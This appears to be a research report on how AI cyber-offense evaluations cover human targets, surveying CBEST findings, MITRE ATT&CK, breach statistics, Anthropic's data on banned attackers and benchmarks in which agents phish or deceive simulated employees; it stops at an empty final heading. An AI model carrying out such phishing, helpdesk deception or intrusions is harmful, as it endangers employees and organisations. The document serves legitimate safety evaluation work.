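The Bank of England (2025) published the main weaknesses from 13 CBEST assessments carried out in 2025, grouped into five areas. Three concern protective technical controls, one concerns detection and response, and one concerns staff culture, awareness and training.

The Bank of England describes three weaknesses among staff that testers exploited. Some firms had staff susceptible to social engineering, either directly through phishing or indirectly because job descriptions or social media had exposed sensitive information. Some had users who routinely kept credentials in unprotected places, such as spreadsheets and open file shares. Others had helpdesks that did little or nothing to check who was contacting them.

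These weaknesses involve people in different ways. Phishing depends on deceiving an employee, but an intruder can use a password left in a shared file without contacting the employee who left it there. A weak helpdesk check is partly a fault in the procedure, since even a careful employee may have no reliable way to confirm a caller's identity. Better training would help with some of these weaknesses, but the helpdesk also needs a better rule for verifying callers.

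Real attackers also exploit the kinds of weaknesses found in testing. In a commentary in the Bank of England report, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre notes that the criminal group Scattered Spider has used social engineering to get helpdesk staff to reset passwords. It also warns that AI has made phishing easier and that staff may find malicious messages increasingly hard to recognise.

Social engineering, compromised suppliers and malicious insiders were among the most common attack scenarios in the 2025 tests. The Bank of England says attackers often get in through spear phishing or a compromised supplier. It reports no findings about entry into buildings, which fits CBEST's caution about physical attacks but does not show that the buildings were secure.

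In the report, the Bank of England also counted 469 successful tactics across the assessments, or about 36 per assessment. In MITRE's catalogue, a tactic is the attacker's aim at a particular stage, and the catalogue lists far fewer than 469. The figure therefore presumably counts successful actions, including many repeats of the same kind. It covers the whole attack, including movement between computers after the testers have got in, so it is not a count of deceived employees.

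The Bank of England does not publish how many of the 469 successes depended on a person. It also does not say how many employees the testers approached or deceived, how many attempts failed, or how many of the 13 assessments revealed each weakness. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate a success rate per person or per message. The report is good evidence that social engineering still works against important British financial firms, but it provides no human baseline to compare an AI system with.

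## Which routes into an organisation pass through a person or a building?

The Bank of England's count of "successful tactics" uses a term from MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques that is a convenient checklist for designing an intrusion test. ATT&CK sorts techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve, so an evaluator has to go through the entries one by one to find which require the attacker to deceive somebody or go to a building.

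### How ATT&CK is organised

The main part of the catalogue, Enterprise, covers the computer systems of ordinary organisations. Separate parts cover mobile devices and industrial control systems. Under each tactic, such as Initial Access, MITRE lists techniques for achieving it, such as phishing. A sub-technique is a more specific version, such as phishing with an attachment. One technique can serve several aims. For example, MITRE lists the use of valid accounts under Initial Access and under the tactics for staying in a network and gaining more privileges. MITRE also records which groups, campaigns and software have used the techniques.

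Version 20 of MITRE ATT&CK has been current since 13 October 2026. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques, 178 groups and 57 campaigns for Enterprise. One of the new campaigns is an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

### The Initial Access techniques

The table follows version 19 of MITRE's list, as it stood in July 2026. Version 20 has five more Enterprise techniques than version 19 had at its release, some of them about AI, so the current list could differ slightly.

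The marks are inferences from MITRE's descriptions, not MITRE's own labels. "Physical presence" means the attacker or an accomplice has to be at or near the target's premises. "Purely technical" means the attacker can use the technique remotely without deceiving anyone.

| Technique | What the attacker uses | Needs a deceived person | Needs physical presence | Can be purely technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
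| Content Injection (T1659) | Malicious content added to online traffic | No | No | Yes |
| Drive-by Compromise (T1189) | A website that attacks the visitor's browser | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) | A weakness in an internet-facing system | No | No | Yes |
| External Remote Services (T1133) | A service for connecting from outside, such as a VPN | Sometimes | No | Yes |
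| Hardware Additions (T1200) | A device added to the target's systems | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Phishing (T1566) | Deceptive electronic messages or calls | Yes | No | No |
| Replication Through Removable Media (T1091) | Malware on a portable drive | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) | A product altered before delivery | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Trusted Relationship (T1199) | Access that another organisation already has | Sometimes | No | Yes |
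| Valid Accounts (T1078) | The credentials of an existing account | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Wi-Fi Networks (T1669) | The target's wireless network | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |

Of the eleven techniques, only Phishing always needs a deceived person, and only Hardware Additions always needs somebody at or near the building. The other nine can work without either. Even a Wi-Fi attack can, because the attacker may remotely take over a neighbour's computer that is within range. A simulated network with no people in it could therefore represent most of the techniques. It may not represent most real attacks, because attackers don't use the eleven techniques equally often and deception can play a part in nine of them.

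### Techniques that work in more than one way

MITRE divides phishing into four sub-techniques, which use attachments, links, third-party services such as social media, and voice calls. All four target a person, but they require different things of the attacker. Someone who sends an attachment only needs an employee to open it, while a caller may have to keep up a conversation and answer questions. A test that used only emails would leave out much of the technique.

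The entry for Valid Accounts covers logging in with real credentials, however the attacker got them. An employee may have given them away, or nobody may have changed a factory-set password. Criminals also sell access to each other. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the US telecoms company, analyses such offers and gives typical prices of around $700 for an ordinary account and around $1,300 for an administrator's account. A buyer doesn't need to deceive anyone, although the seller may have done so.

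In a Trusted Relationship attack, the attacker uses the access of a supplier or partner. The attacker must first obtain that access, perhaps by deceiving the supplier's staff or exploiting its software. If a bank's IT contractor falls for a message, nobody at the bank has made a mistake, so an evaluation that included only the bank's employees would miss that case.

MITRE's entry for Hardware Additions describes the device and what it can do, but not how someone got close enough to attach it. An outsider might have to deceive a receptionist, while an employee who works in the room would not. If the attacker tampers with the equipment before the customer receives it, MITRE classes the attack as Supply Chain Compromise, and nobody has to visit the customer.

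Removable media are the hardest route to classify. Someone has to insert the drive, but that person need not be the attacker or someone the attacker lied to. MITRE's description includes attackers who compromise the system that first formatted the drive, in which case an employee could carry the malware in while doing their normal job. MITRE notes that removable media can reach networks with no outside connection, where most of the other routes would fail.

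### Deception outside Initial Access

An evaluator who looked only at Initial Access would miss several techniques that involve people. MITRE lists Phishing for Information under Reconnaissance, and in this technique the attacker seeks useful information from the victim rather than access. Internal Spearphishing comes later, when an attacker who controls one employee's account uses it to deceive colleagues. An attacker can also impersonate an executive or supplier to get a payment approved, and may not need to enter the network.

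MITRE reorganised part of this material in version 19 of ATT&CK, released on 28 April 2026. It split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth, which covers hiding from defenders, and Defense Impairment, which covers damaging their tools, according to the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026). MITRE also added a technique called Social Engineering under Stealth. Its number is T1684, and the existing entries for Impersonation and Email Spoofing became its sub-techniques, according to *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) by the security company Positive Technologies.

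Social engineering falls under Stealth because it is meant to leave few technical traces. In the definition reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, the attacker influences users to give access, approve changes, disclose information or follow instructions "while minimizing technical indicators". If a helpdesk employee resets a password for an impostor, the security software records an ordinary reset by an authorised person, and there may be no malicious program for it to find.

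Phishing stayed under Initial Access, even though the definition of Social Engineering mentions phishing and voice calls as common patterns. The two entries overlap, so a call to a helpdesk could fit either. Someone who read only the Social Engineering entry would find two sub-techniques and miss the four kinds of phishing.

Version 19 also adds entries for preparing a deception. One covers querying public AI services to research an organisation and its staff, and others cover producing written, audio and visual material, with or without AI. An evaluation that gave the AI system a finished dossier on each target would leave this work out.

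### What ATT&CK cannot provide

MITRE (2026) describes the ATT&CK catalogue as "grounded in real-world observations". This keeps out speculation, but a new method can enter the catalogue only after someone has been observed using it. TIBER-EU deals with the same problem through scenario-X, the one scenario that may depart from the threat intelligence. An AI evaluation based only on ATT&CK would have no such scenario, which matters if AI systems find ways in that human attackers have not tried.

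The catalogue also gives no figures for how often attackers use each technique or how hard it is. Exploiting a web server and adding a device each get one entry, though the first is among the most common ways in and the second hardly appears in incident statistics. So a model that can carry out nine of the eleven techniques is not necessarily more dangerous than one that can carry out two.

ATT&CK barely covers entry to buildings. Among its Initial Access techniques, Hardware Additions applies once someone has reached the equipment, and Wi-Fi Networks requires only a device within wireless range. Neither covers getting past a guard or a locked door. This is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks on computers, but testers who need to plan or score an attempt at physical entry need categories from elsewhere. Some AI benchmarks also use ATT&CK's categories, and their designers would have the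 same problem.

### How often attackers use each route

Incident reports can supply some of the missing frequencies. Verizon analysed more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. In *M-Trends 2026* (2026), Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, covers the intrusions it investigated during 2025. The table gives each company's figures for how the attackers got in.

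| Way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing without live contact | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Live deception | 6% ("pretexting") | 11% (voice phishing) |
| Stolen or abused credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Foothold left by another attacker | No separate figure | 10% |
| Insiders | Excluded | 6% |

Verizon and Mandiant agree that exploits are the most common way in, at just under a third of cases. Adding the two rows for direct deception gives 22% of Verizon's cases and 17% of Mandiant's. These totals are probably too low, because some of the stolen credentials will have come from an earlier deception, and some of the footholds that Mandiant attributes to another attacker may have begun with a phishing email.

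Most of the insiders Mandiant reported were North Korean IT workers, who typically get remote jobs by deceiving recruiters with false identities. Mandiant also found criminals bribing employees and contractors for their credentials, a tactic the ECB forbids testers to use.

Neither company gives a figure for entry into buildings, so their statistics are not evidence that physical entry is a common route. Such attacks may be rare, or investigators may seldom recognise them.

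### Why the shares differ

Part of the difference is due to how each firm gathers its cases. Verizon combines data from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms, and adds cases in bulk from large extortion campaigns. Mandiant counts only its own investigations, and calculates its percentages from those in which it could identify the way in. Its clients hired a specialist firm, so they are unlikely to be typical victims.

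The companies also define deception differently. Verizon calls it phishing when the attacker sends a message and waits, and pretexting when the attacker interacts with the victim by phone, text or email. A scam phone call is therefore pretexting for Verizon, voice phishing for Mandiant and a sub-technique of phishing for MITRE. An evaluator who quoted a "phishing rate" without defining it could be off by a factor of two or more.

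Verizon's shares count only the first action that investigators could establish. For example, attackers abused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches but began with them in only 13%. That 13% would have been 16% if Verizon had not added pretexting to its list of entry routes this year.

Verizon also reports a "human element" in 62% of breaches. This measure is much broader than deception at the point of entry, so it is not the share of attacks that need a human target.

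The mix also varies with the victim and the system. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) puts exploits at 22% and phishing at 20% among financial and insurance firms. In Mandiant's investigations of cloud systems, voice phishing was the most common route, at 23%, and exploits accounted for only 6%, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek. Weighting the parts of an AI evaluation by frequency would therefore require first deciding what kind of organisation it represents.

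The figures also change quickly. Mandiant traced 22% of intrusions to email phishing in 2022 and 6% in 2025, though revised categories in the latest report may explain some of the fall. It considers live deception harder for automated defences to stop. If attackers are moving from emails to conversations, a test that measures only how well a model writes emails will become less informative.

Phishing's share of breaches doesn't measure how often it succeeds. It could account for 16% of breaches because it often works or because attackers send enormous numbers of messages. Verizon reports click rates from simulated attacks that companies run on their own staff. The median was 1.4% for email campaigns and about 2% for campaigns by phone call or text message. The phone figure comes from only 35 campaigns, compared with 8,395 for email, and a click does not necessarily give an attacker access.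 Still, these numbers are closer to a human baseline than anything in the Bank of England's findings.

### What attackers ask AI to help with

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has data on a different question, namely which techniques attackers want AI to help with. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched the summary to version 18 of ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations across all 14 of its tactics.

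The most common use was building tools, mostly malware, which about 69% of the accounts sought help with. Only 6.5% used a model for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network.

Verizon's report, which used the first 11 months of the same data and covered 793 attackers, has the clearest figures on initial access. Of 837 observations of AI help with getting in, 44% concerned phishing and 32% exploiting vulnerabilities. The attackers most often sought help with phishing, the only technique in MITRE's list that always requires deceiving a person, so a hacking test without people cannot measure it.

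This evidence is limited because it covers only one company's models and attackers whom Anthropic caught, and because Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to map. It excludes careful attackers and those who use other developers' models or run open ones themselves. The observations include requests for help as well as actions that a model carried out, so they do not establish that a model deceived anyone or that an attack succeeded.

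Verizon compared the 44% with its own breach data, in which phishing's share has barely changed for several years. It suggested that AI may not be making phishing more successful against the organisations it studies, even if AI helps less experienced attackers write better messages. That is plausible, but a steady share is weak evidence for it, because if AI made phishing and exploits more successful at the same rate, breaches could rise without changing either share.

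Attackers' use of AI also shifted during the year. From the first half to the second, observations of phishing fell by 8.6%, while observations of account discovery, which usually happens after entry, rose by 8.9%. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a move from preparation to live operations, though they accept that better detection may have contributed to the increase in risk they measured.

Guru and colleagues also found that counting techniques is a poor way to judge how dangerous an attacker is. They gave the highest possible risk score to the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, but that group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them by having Claude carry out many stages of the attack in sequence and decide what to do next. ATT&CK had no entry for this when Guru and colleagues wrote in June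 2026. MITRE added AI-focused techniques in October, so the criticism may be partly out of date. However, an evaluation that tested each technique separately would still not measure whether a model can combine them, for instance by using what an employee reveals to choose its next technical step.

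## What do current AI cyber evaluations cover, and where are people left out?

Most AI cyber evaluations test techniques separately, though newer designs combine them into longer attacks. The five main designs are knowledge questions, capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, exploit-writing benchmarks, cyber ranges and tests on live networks. Each is closer to a real intrusion than the one before, but nearly all the added realism is in the computers, and the employees who would use them are almost always missing.

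### Knowledge questions

The simplest design is a quiz. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) presents a MITRE framework for testing how well AI systems can carry out cyberattacks or help with them. One of its three trial benchmarks is a multiple-choice test about attackers' methods. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 became the first model to answer more than 90% of the questions correctly. Leading models have improved so much since then that the test probably no longer distinguishes between them.

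Developers also use quizzes. Amazon gave its Nova Premier model one attempt at each question in public question sets about subjects such as secure coding and network forensics, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025).

A quiz may include questions about phishing, but it has no people for the model to deceive. A correct answer shows only that the model knows how phishing works, not that anyone would believe its messages.

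### Capture-the-flag tasks

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task requires the model to act. In *Cybench* (2024), a benchmark from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, an AI agent works on hacking puzzles from human competitions and succeeds if it finds the hidden string. The designers split the tasks into steps to credit partial progress. The fastest human team's time on each puzzle gives a measure of its difficulty.

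In August 2024, the best agents tested on the Cybench benchmark solved tasks that had taken human teams up to 11 minutes. The hardest task had taken almost 25 hours. The top Cybench score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems' hacking skills. Irregular took some of these figures from developers who had used only part of the benchmark, so the scores are not perfectly comparable.

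Researchers have also used CTF tasks to measure how much AI helps people. For *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, the US research organisation RAND gave half the participants AI tools, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and compared them with the rest. It generally found no statistically significant benefit from the tools in completing three full attack chains.

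That finding was soon out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each CTF challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. In the earlier study, people almost never solved the harder challenges, even with a chatbot and eight hours.

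Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these tasks. Their retest measured the agent rather than novices using it, but their prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they intervened little except when a process hung. A developer would therefore struggle to use CTF tasks to argue that a leading model cannot raise a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the threshold in Goemans and colleagues' safety case.

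The people in these studies are competitors and users, not targets.

### Exploit-writing benchmarks

Some benchmarks use real software instead of invented puzzles. In ExploitBench, an agent must write working exploits for publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, according to *StealthBench* (2026). In CyberGym, agents look for flaws in software projects and exploit them. Agents have found flaws that the projects' maintainers had missed, according to *SecRespond* (2026).

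Irregular's *FrontierCyber* sets up real systems with their own defences. Every run begins from the same configuration and has the same objective, but the model chooses its own route. This lets the evaluators compare models without planting a flaw for them to find.

Irregular also keeps a private set of tasks. The hardest ones require a model to find vulnerabilities and build an exploit from start to finish, sometimes by chaining several flaws. Leading models scored near zero on these until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late that autumn. The 60% figure is a year old and averages several models and setups, so the best current models probably do better.

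These benchmarks cover the part of initial access that does not depend on an employee. That part is important, because Verizon and Mandiant both found that exploits are the most common way into an organisation.

### Cyber ranges

Ghanem gave several reasons why AISI moved from CTF tasks to ranges. CTF tasks mostly run on Linux servers and usually involve a few machines that can all connect to each other. They contain few false leads, require little of the tedious searching needed in a real network, and rarely include monitoring that might catch an intruder. AISI therefore designed its ranges with several operating systems, separate network zones and defensive tools. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* similarly tests models on whole scenarios, because isolated tasks miss the uncertainty of a real attack and the way its steps depend on each other.

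Models now do well on such networks, and Mythos Preview has completed both of AISI's ranges. Sperisen and colleagues expect that ranges without active defenders will soon stop being informative, as CTF tasks already have.

Success on a cyber range does not always carry over to a real network. Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University built Incalmo, a toolkit that turns a model's plans into computer commands, and reported that models using it could carry out multistage attacks on networks with dozens of machines. When other researchers tried Incalmo on a live university network, it stalled during early reconnaissance and found nothing, which they blamed on the rigid way it divides work.

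Ranges could include simulated employees, but AISI's did not when Ghanem described them in February 2025. His example of a realistic clue was a PDF in one part of the network that reveals how another part works. An attacker in such a range can benefit from an employee's carelessness but has no employee to talk to.

### A live network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried Incalmo in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. In this Stanford-led study, ten security professionals and several AI agents looked for vulnerabilities in a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work, and the researchers scored the longest-running agents on their first ten hours. The testers started with what TIBER-EU would call a leg-up: an account with a student's permissions and access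 to parts of the network that outsiders cannot reach.

The researchers awarded points for each valid vulnerability instead of setting a single goal. Each finding earned 1 to 8 points for severity, plus a technical score that added the difficulty of finding the flaw to the difficulty of exploiting it. If a tester only confirmed the flaw, the researchers subtracted a fifth of the exploit difficulty instead of adding it. For example, a critical flaw with a difficulty of 3 on both scales was worth 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 points to a tester who exploited it, and 3 − 0.6 + 8 = 10.4 points to one who only confirmed it.

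The researchers' own agent system, ARTEMIS, uses one model to supervise others. The better of its two versions scored 95.2 points and came second, behind one professional with 111.4 and ahead of the other nine professionals. Nine of its 11 findings were valid. The cheaper version, at about $18 an hour instead of $59, came seventh and beat five professionals. Each version had only one scored run, so luck may have affected the ranking. Both also used 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which current models outperform.

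Real staff and students used this network, but the researchers did not allow the agents to deceive them. Their ethics statement classifies attempted social engineering and phishing as unsafe, along with service outages and permanent data loss. A monitor watched each session and could stop it. The agents' written instructions did not mention deception, so the ban seems to have depended largely on the monitor.

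Lin and colleagues did not observe any participant attempting deception. This is weak evidence about what the agents would do in an attack, because their task was to find flaws in machines. A model trying to reach a payment system would have more reason to contact an employee.

The test did include one technical part of phishing. A professional found a mail server that let anyone send properly signed university emails without logging in. ARTEMIS missed this flaw in its main runs but found it when the researchers gave it hints. The flaw would make a false message look more credible, but nobody received one, so the test did not measure whether an agent could write one that people would act on.

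The test also had no blue team. The university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They criticise earlier benchmarks for omitting key parts of real-world risk, and their own test added a live network, but it left out phishing, which they name among the methods behind most real breaches.

### Frameworks that follow the stages of an attack

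Separate tests can leave gaps that nobody notices, so some researchers have started from a list of attack stages and looked for a test to fit each one. This should make any missing human steps obvious, but the three main frameworks handle those steps quite differently.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the final action on the target. They studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven representative types of attack. The first is phishing, which they describe as a top route for initial access.

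They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most resources, reasoning that AI changes little if it only saves resources at a stage that needs few. Ten security experts at Google estimated what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks, such as Stuxnet and WannaCry. They estimated that preparing the malicious tools would take about 36% of the resources on average, and delivering them about 8%. These attacks were exceptionally damaging, so the shares may not hold for an ordinary intrusion at a bank.

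The researchers list three bottlenecks for phishing, which do not include persuading the recipient: gathering information about the target, creating the malicious content and sending it. The benchmark consists of 50 private CTF tasks, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, solved 11 of them. The published list of techniques covered by those tasks does not include phishing, and its entries for the delivery stage are technical, such as intercepting traffic.

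Rodriguez and colleagues nevertheless include phishing in their chart of how much AI could reduce attackers' costs. That entry is presumably based on tests of related skills, such as researching a target. The framework recommends environments with "simulated user behavior", but the 50 tasks do not appear to test deception.

According to the trade publication SC Media, OCCULT's scenarios range from a model helping a person prepare a social engineering attack to a fully automated attack. In the first case, a human does the deceiving. Besides giving models the multiple-choice test, Kouremetis and colleagues tested them as agents in CyberLayer, MITRE's simulation of cyber operations. Their summary of the results does not mention phishing or specify whether CyberLayer contains simulated users.

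The *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) follows MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue most closely. Each of its 15 challenges is based on an ATT&CK technique and requires the agent to obtain a hidden string. The designers say the challenges cover every ATT&CK tactic, but none falls under Resource Development, the tactic for preparing resources such as accounts and infrastructure. The best result in the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) is a 73% success rate for GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

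For Initial Access, 3CB has a challenge called "spearphish". The agent learns in advance that the target opens every link it receives by email. The agent must get the target to visit an address, then read a string from the resulting connection. This tests technical skill, but a model with no ability to persuade could pass because the target would open the link whatever the message said. An evaluator who saw only that 3CB covers Initial Access might think it also tests deception.

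The benchmark's designers describe their challenges as a sample and have invited others to add more. The sample is small compared with the range of techniques attackers use. The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity had used AI for 482 different sub-techniques.

### Why evaluators leave people out

Evaluators have published several reasons for the way they design their tests. Only a few of those reasons are directly about human targets.

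Ghanem gave the most direct explanation of why AISI left deception out. By February 2025, its cyber team had cut back on randomised trials of spear phishing because it considered the risk well evidenced. He thought another good trial would still be useful, but the team preferred to work on threats that better suited its skills. AISI still took the danger of deception seriously, and a low score on a cyber range is not evidence that the danger is small.

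AISI often has only a short time with a model before release, which also favours tests that a program can grade. For *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) wrote 100 requests that an attacker might make to a chatbot, choosing techniques for which they could check the answers automatically. None of the requests covered initial access, which they said depends on the exact target.

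The need for automatic scoring is a weaker reason to leave people out of evaluations now that one model can judge another. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a judge model scored several models' attempts at spear phishing and rated GPT-4 Turbo the most successful. A judge's rating is not the same as an employee's reaction, though. The evaluation also tested persuasion separately, so it could not show whether a model would use what an employee told it in the next technical step.

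Evaluations also need to be repeatable. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) describes a persistent trade-off between rigour and realism in tests of AI hacking. The 3CB designers reset their environment after every run so that each attempt is independent. Without such resets, one run can affect another. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model take advantage of progress that a different model had already made on the same target. These researchers were discussing computers, but employees are even harder to reset because they may remember an earlier attempt.

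Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, but warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Results would presumably also depend on who the human targets are, since a model that deceived a new employee might fail with an experienced one.

Finally, ethics can keep people out of these tests. Lin and colleagues required informed consent from the professionals they recruited, but the university's other users had not agreed to take part. The study's ban on phishing protected those users, but it also means that the test on the most realistic network in this group provides no evidence about deception.

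### The case against relying on capability scores

Lukošiūtė and Swanda criticize AI cyber evaluations more broadly, arguing that risk depends on how often attackers would use a capability and how much harm it would do. A benchmark score helps estimate only the first, and how often attackers use a capability also depends on its cost, ease of use and the chance of detection.

In Lukošiūtė and Swanda's own test, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with at least 90% of the 100 requests and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. They still judged the risk to be moderate, because the answers would speed up known techniques but would not enable complete novices to run a whole attack. The RAND retest has weakened the claim about novices, at least for the technical steps, but the general argument does not depend on that claim.

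Despite this criticism, Lukošiūtė and Swanda do not ask for more tests with people. They are sceptical of research on AI-written phishing emails, partly because the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group recorded a sudden drop that year and attributed it to the closure of a free domain-name service. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails is probably not what limits attackers, though they accept that slow adoption could also explain the figures.

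They also cite the researcher Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a study of how convincing AI-written emails are may be measuring the wrong skill.

These are good reasons to doubt that fluent emails alone make a model dangerous. They apply best to mass fraud, in which the scammer does not care who answers. An intruder trying to enter a particular bank cannot rely on whoever happens to respond and may need to convince a specific employee or helpdesk. The number of reported phishing attacks also does not measure how often they succeed or how well a model can hold a conversation. Mandiant's 2025 cases included more voice phishing than email phishing.

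Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend that evaluators model the documented behaviour of real attackers and compare AI with the tools attackers already have. Real attackers deceive helpdesk staff, so an evaluation that followed this advice would include some human targets. It would have to measure whether the deception gave the attacker useful access and what resources it took, rather than how well the model writes.

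### Coverage by stage and target

In the table, "not stated" means that the documents discussed above do not give the information. Puzzles and software benchmarks probably have nobody to deceive. The table also includes CyberModelArena, a 2026 benchmark from the security company Wiz that *SecRespond* describes as covering the full attack lifecycle. The table has no column for premises because none of these documents describes a building as a target.

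| Evaluation | Stages covered | Technical target | Person to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCCULT, multiple-choice test | Knowledge only | None | None |
| OCCULT, agent tests | Not stated | Simulated network | Not stated |
| Cybench | Separate hacking puzzles | Contained machines | Not stated |
| ExploitBench | Exploitation | Software with known flaws | Not stated |
| CyberGym | Finding and exploiting flaws | Real software projects | Not stated |
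| FrontierCyber | Any route to a fixed objective | Real systems in a controlled setting | Not stated |
| CyberModelArena | Full attack lifecycle, in five categories | Not stated | Not stated |
| AISI's ranges | From initial network access onwards | Simulated networks | None as of February 2025 |
| Google DeepMind's framework | All seven stages of its attack chain | CTF tasks, some in simulated networks | Phishing is an attack type, but not a listed technique |
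| 3CB | 13 of the 14 ATT&CK tactics | Contained machines | Simulated target that opens every link |
| Lin and colleagues' live test | Reconnaissance, entry and later steps, starting with a student account | Live university network | Real people present, but deception banned |

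## What has been found when AI systems try to deceive simulated or real people?

A few tests give an AI system somebody to deceive. One benchmark includes simulated employees in a longer attack, and another has a model talk to a simulated victim but gives it no network to break into afterwards. Experiments with real people mostly end with an email or a phone call. None of these tests follows an AI system from deceiving a real person to reaching a protected computer.

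### Simulated employees inside an attack

The simulated employees are in CyScenarioBench, the benchmark Irregular built to test whole scenarios. Irregular starts from real incidents and works out which decisions the attackers made and what limited them. It turns each incident into an attack tree, a diagram of alternative routes to a goal that lists the conditions for each step, and then builds a new network to match. It keeps the scenarios private so that a model cannot succeed by remembering a published solution.

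CyScenarioBench has three levels. The task level tests a single skill, such as writing code. The path level also tests planning, because the model has to follow one branch of the attack tree through several steps. The campaign level covers the whole attack, with several possible routes, obstacles and incomplete information. Campaigns are the most realistic and the hardest to design.

The simulated employees' communication style and level of caution depend on their role in the organisation. Irregular says the employees' decisions reflect behaviour observed in security research. To deceive them, a model has to keep its story consistent over several exchanges and adapt when an employee becomes suspicious. In some scenarios, the model also has to find credentials in simulated meeting recordings.

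The model can use what it gets from an employee in its next technical step, as a real intruder would. Irregular admits that a simulation cannot fully reproduce the complexity, defenders or human factors of a real organisation, and that Irregular's tools for measuring how errors build up over a long attack are still coarse. It also says the benchmark doesn't yet properly cover several AI agents working together, or how a model's settings affect its performance.

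Scores on CyScenarioBench have risen quickly. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.2-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, did not complete any of the benchmark's evaluations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 28%. The set had shrunk to ten scenarios when Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten at least once and averaged 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

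OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats these results but, like Irregular's own reports, gives only an overall score. Neither company says how many scenarios involve employees or how often GPT-6 Astra deceived one. The model failed only one scenario completely, so if at least two scenarios required deceiving a simulated employee, it must have done so at least once. But a campaign has several routes, and a model good at exploiting software might never need to contact anyone. When a run fails, readers also can't tell whether an employee refused to help or an exploit didn't work.

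### A simulated victim and nothing else

Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* tested social engineering on its own in 2024. A language model generated profiles of imaginary victims, with details such as occupation, interests and cultural background. A model then played each victim in a conversation with the model under test, which tried to build rapport and persuade the victim to do something unsafe, such as installing malware or revealing confidential information.

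Each tested model had 250 of these conversations, and a judge model graded the results. Meta's researchers use "judge LLM" for both the model that plays the victim and the one that grades the results. If these were the same model, any blind spot it had would affect both the conversation and the score.

To check the automated judge, four people rated the models' conversations on the same ten cases without knowing which model had produced each one. They scored persuasion from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, Meta's own Llama 3 405B averaged 2.62, and Mixtral 8x22B averaged 1.53. The human and automated scores correlated strongly (0.89), though the sample was small.

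Meta concluded that its models could help scale up moderately convincing spear phishing, but were unlikely to add much risk beyond that of other available models. All these models are now far behind the best ones, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

The method is still attractive because it is fast and cheap and treats every model the same way. But the human raters only judged how persuasive a conversation looked to an outsider, and Meta's researchers warn that their simulated victims "may not behave like real people".

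### Experiments with real people

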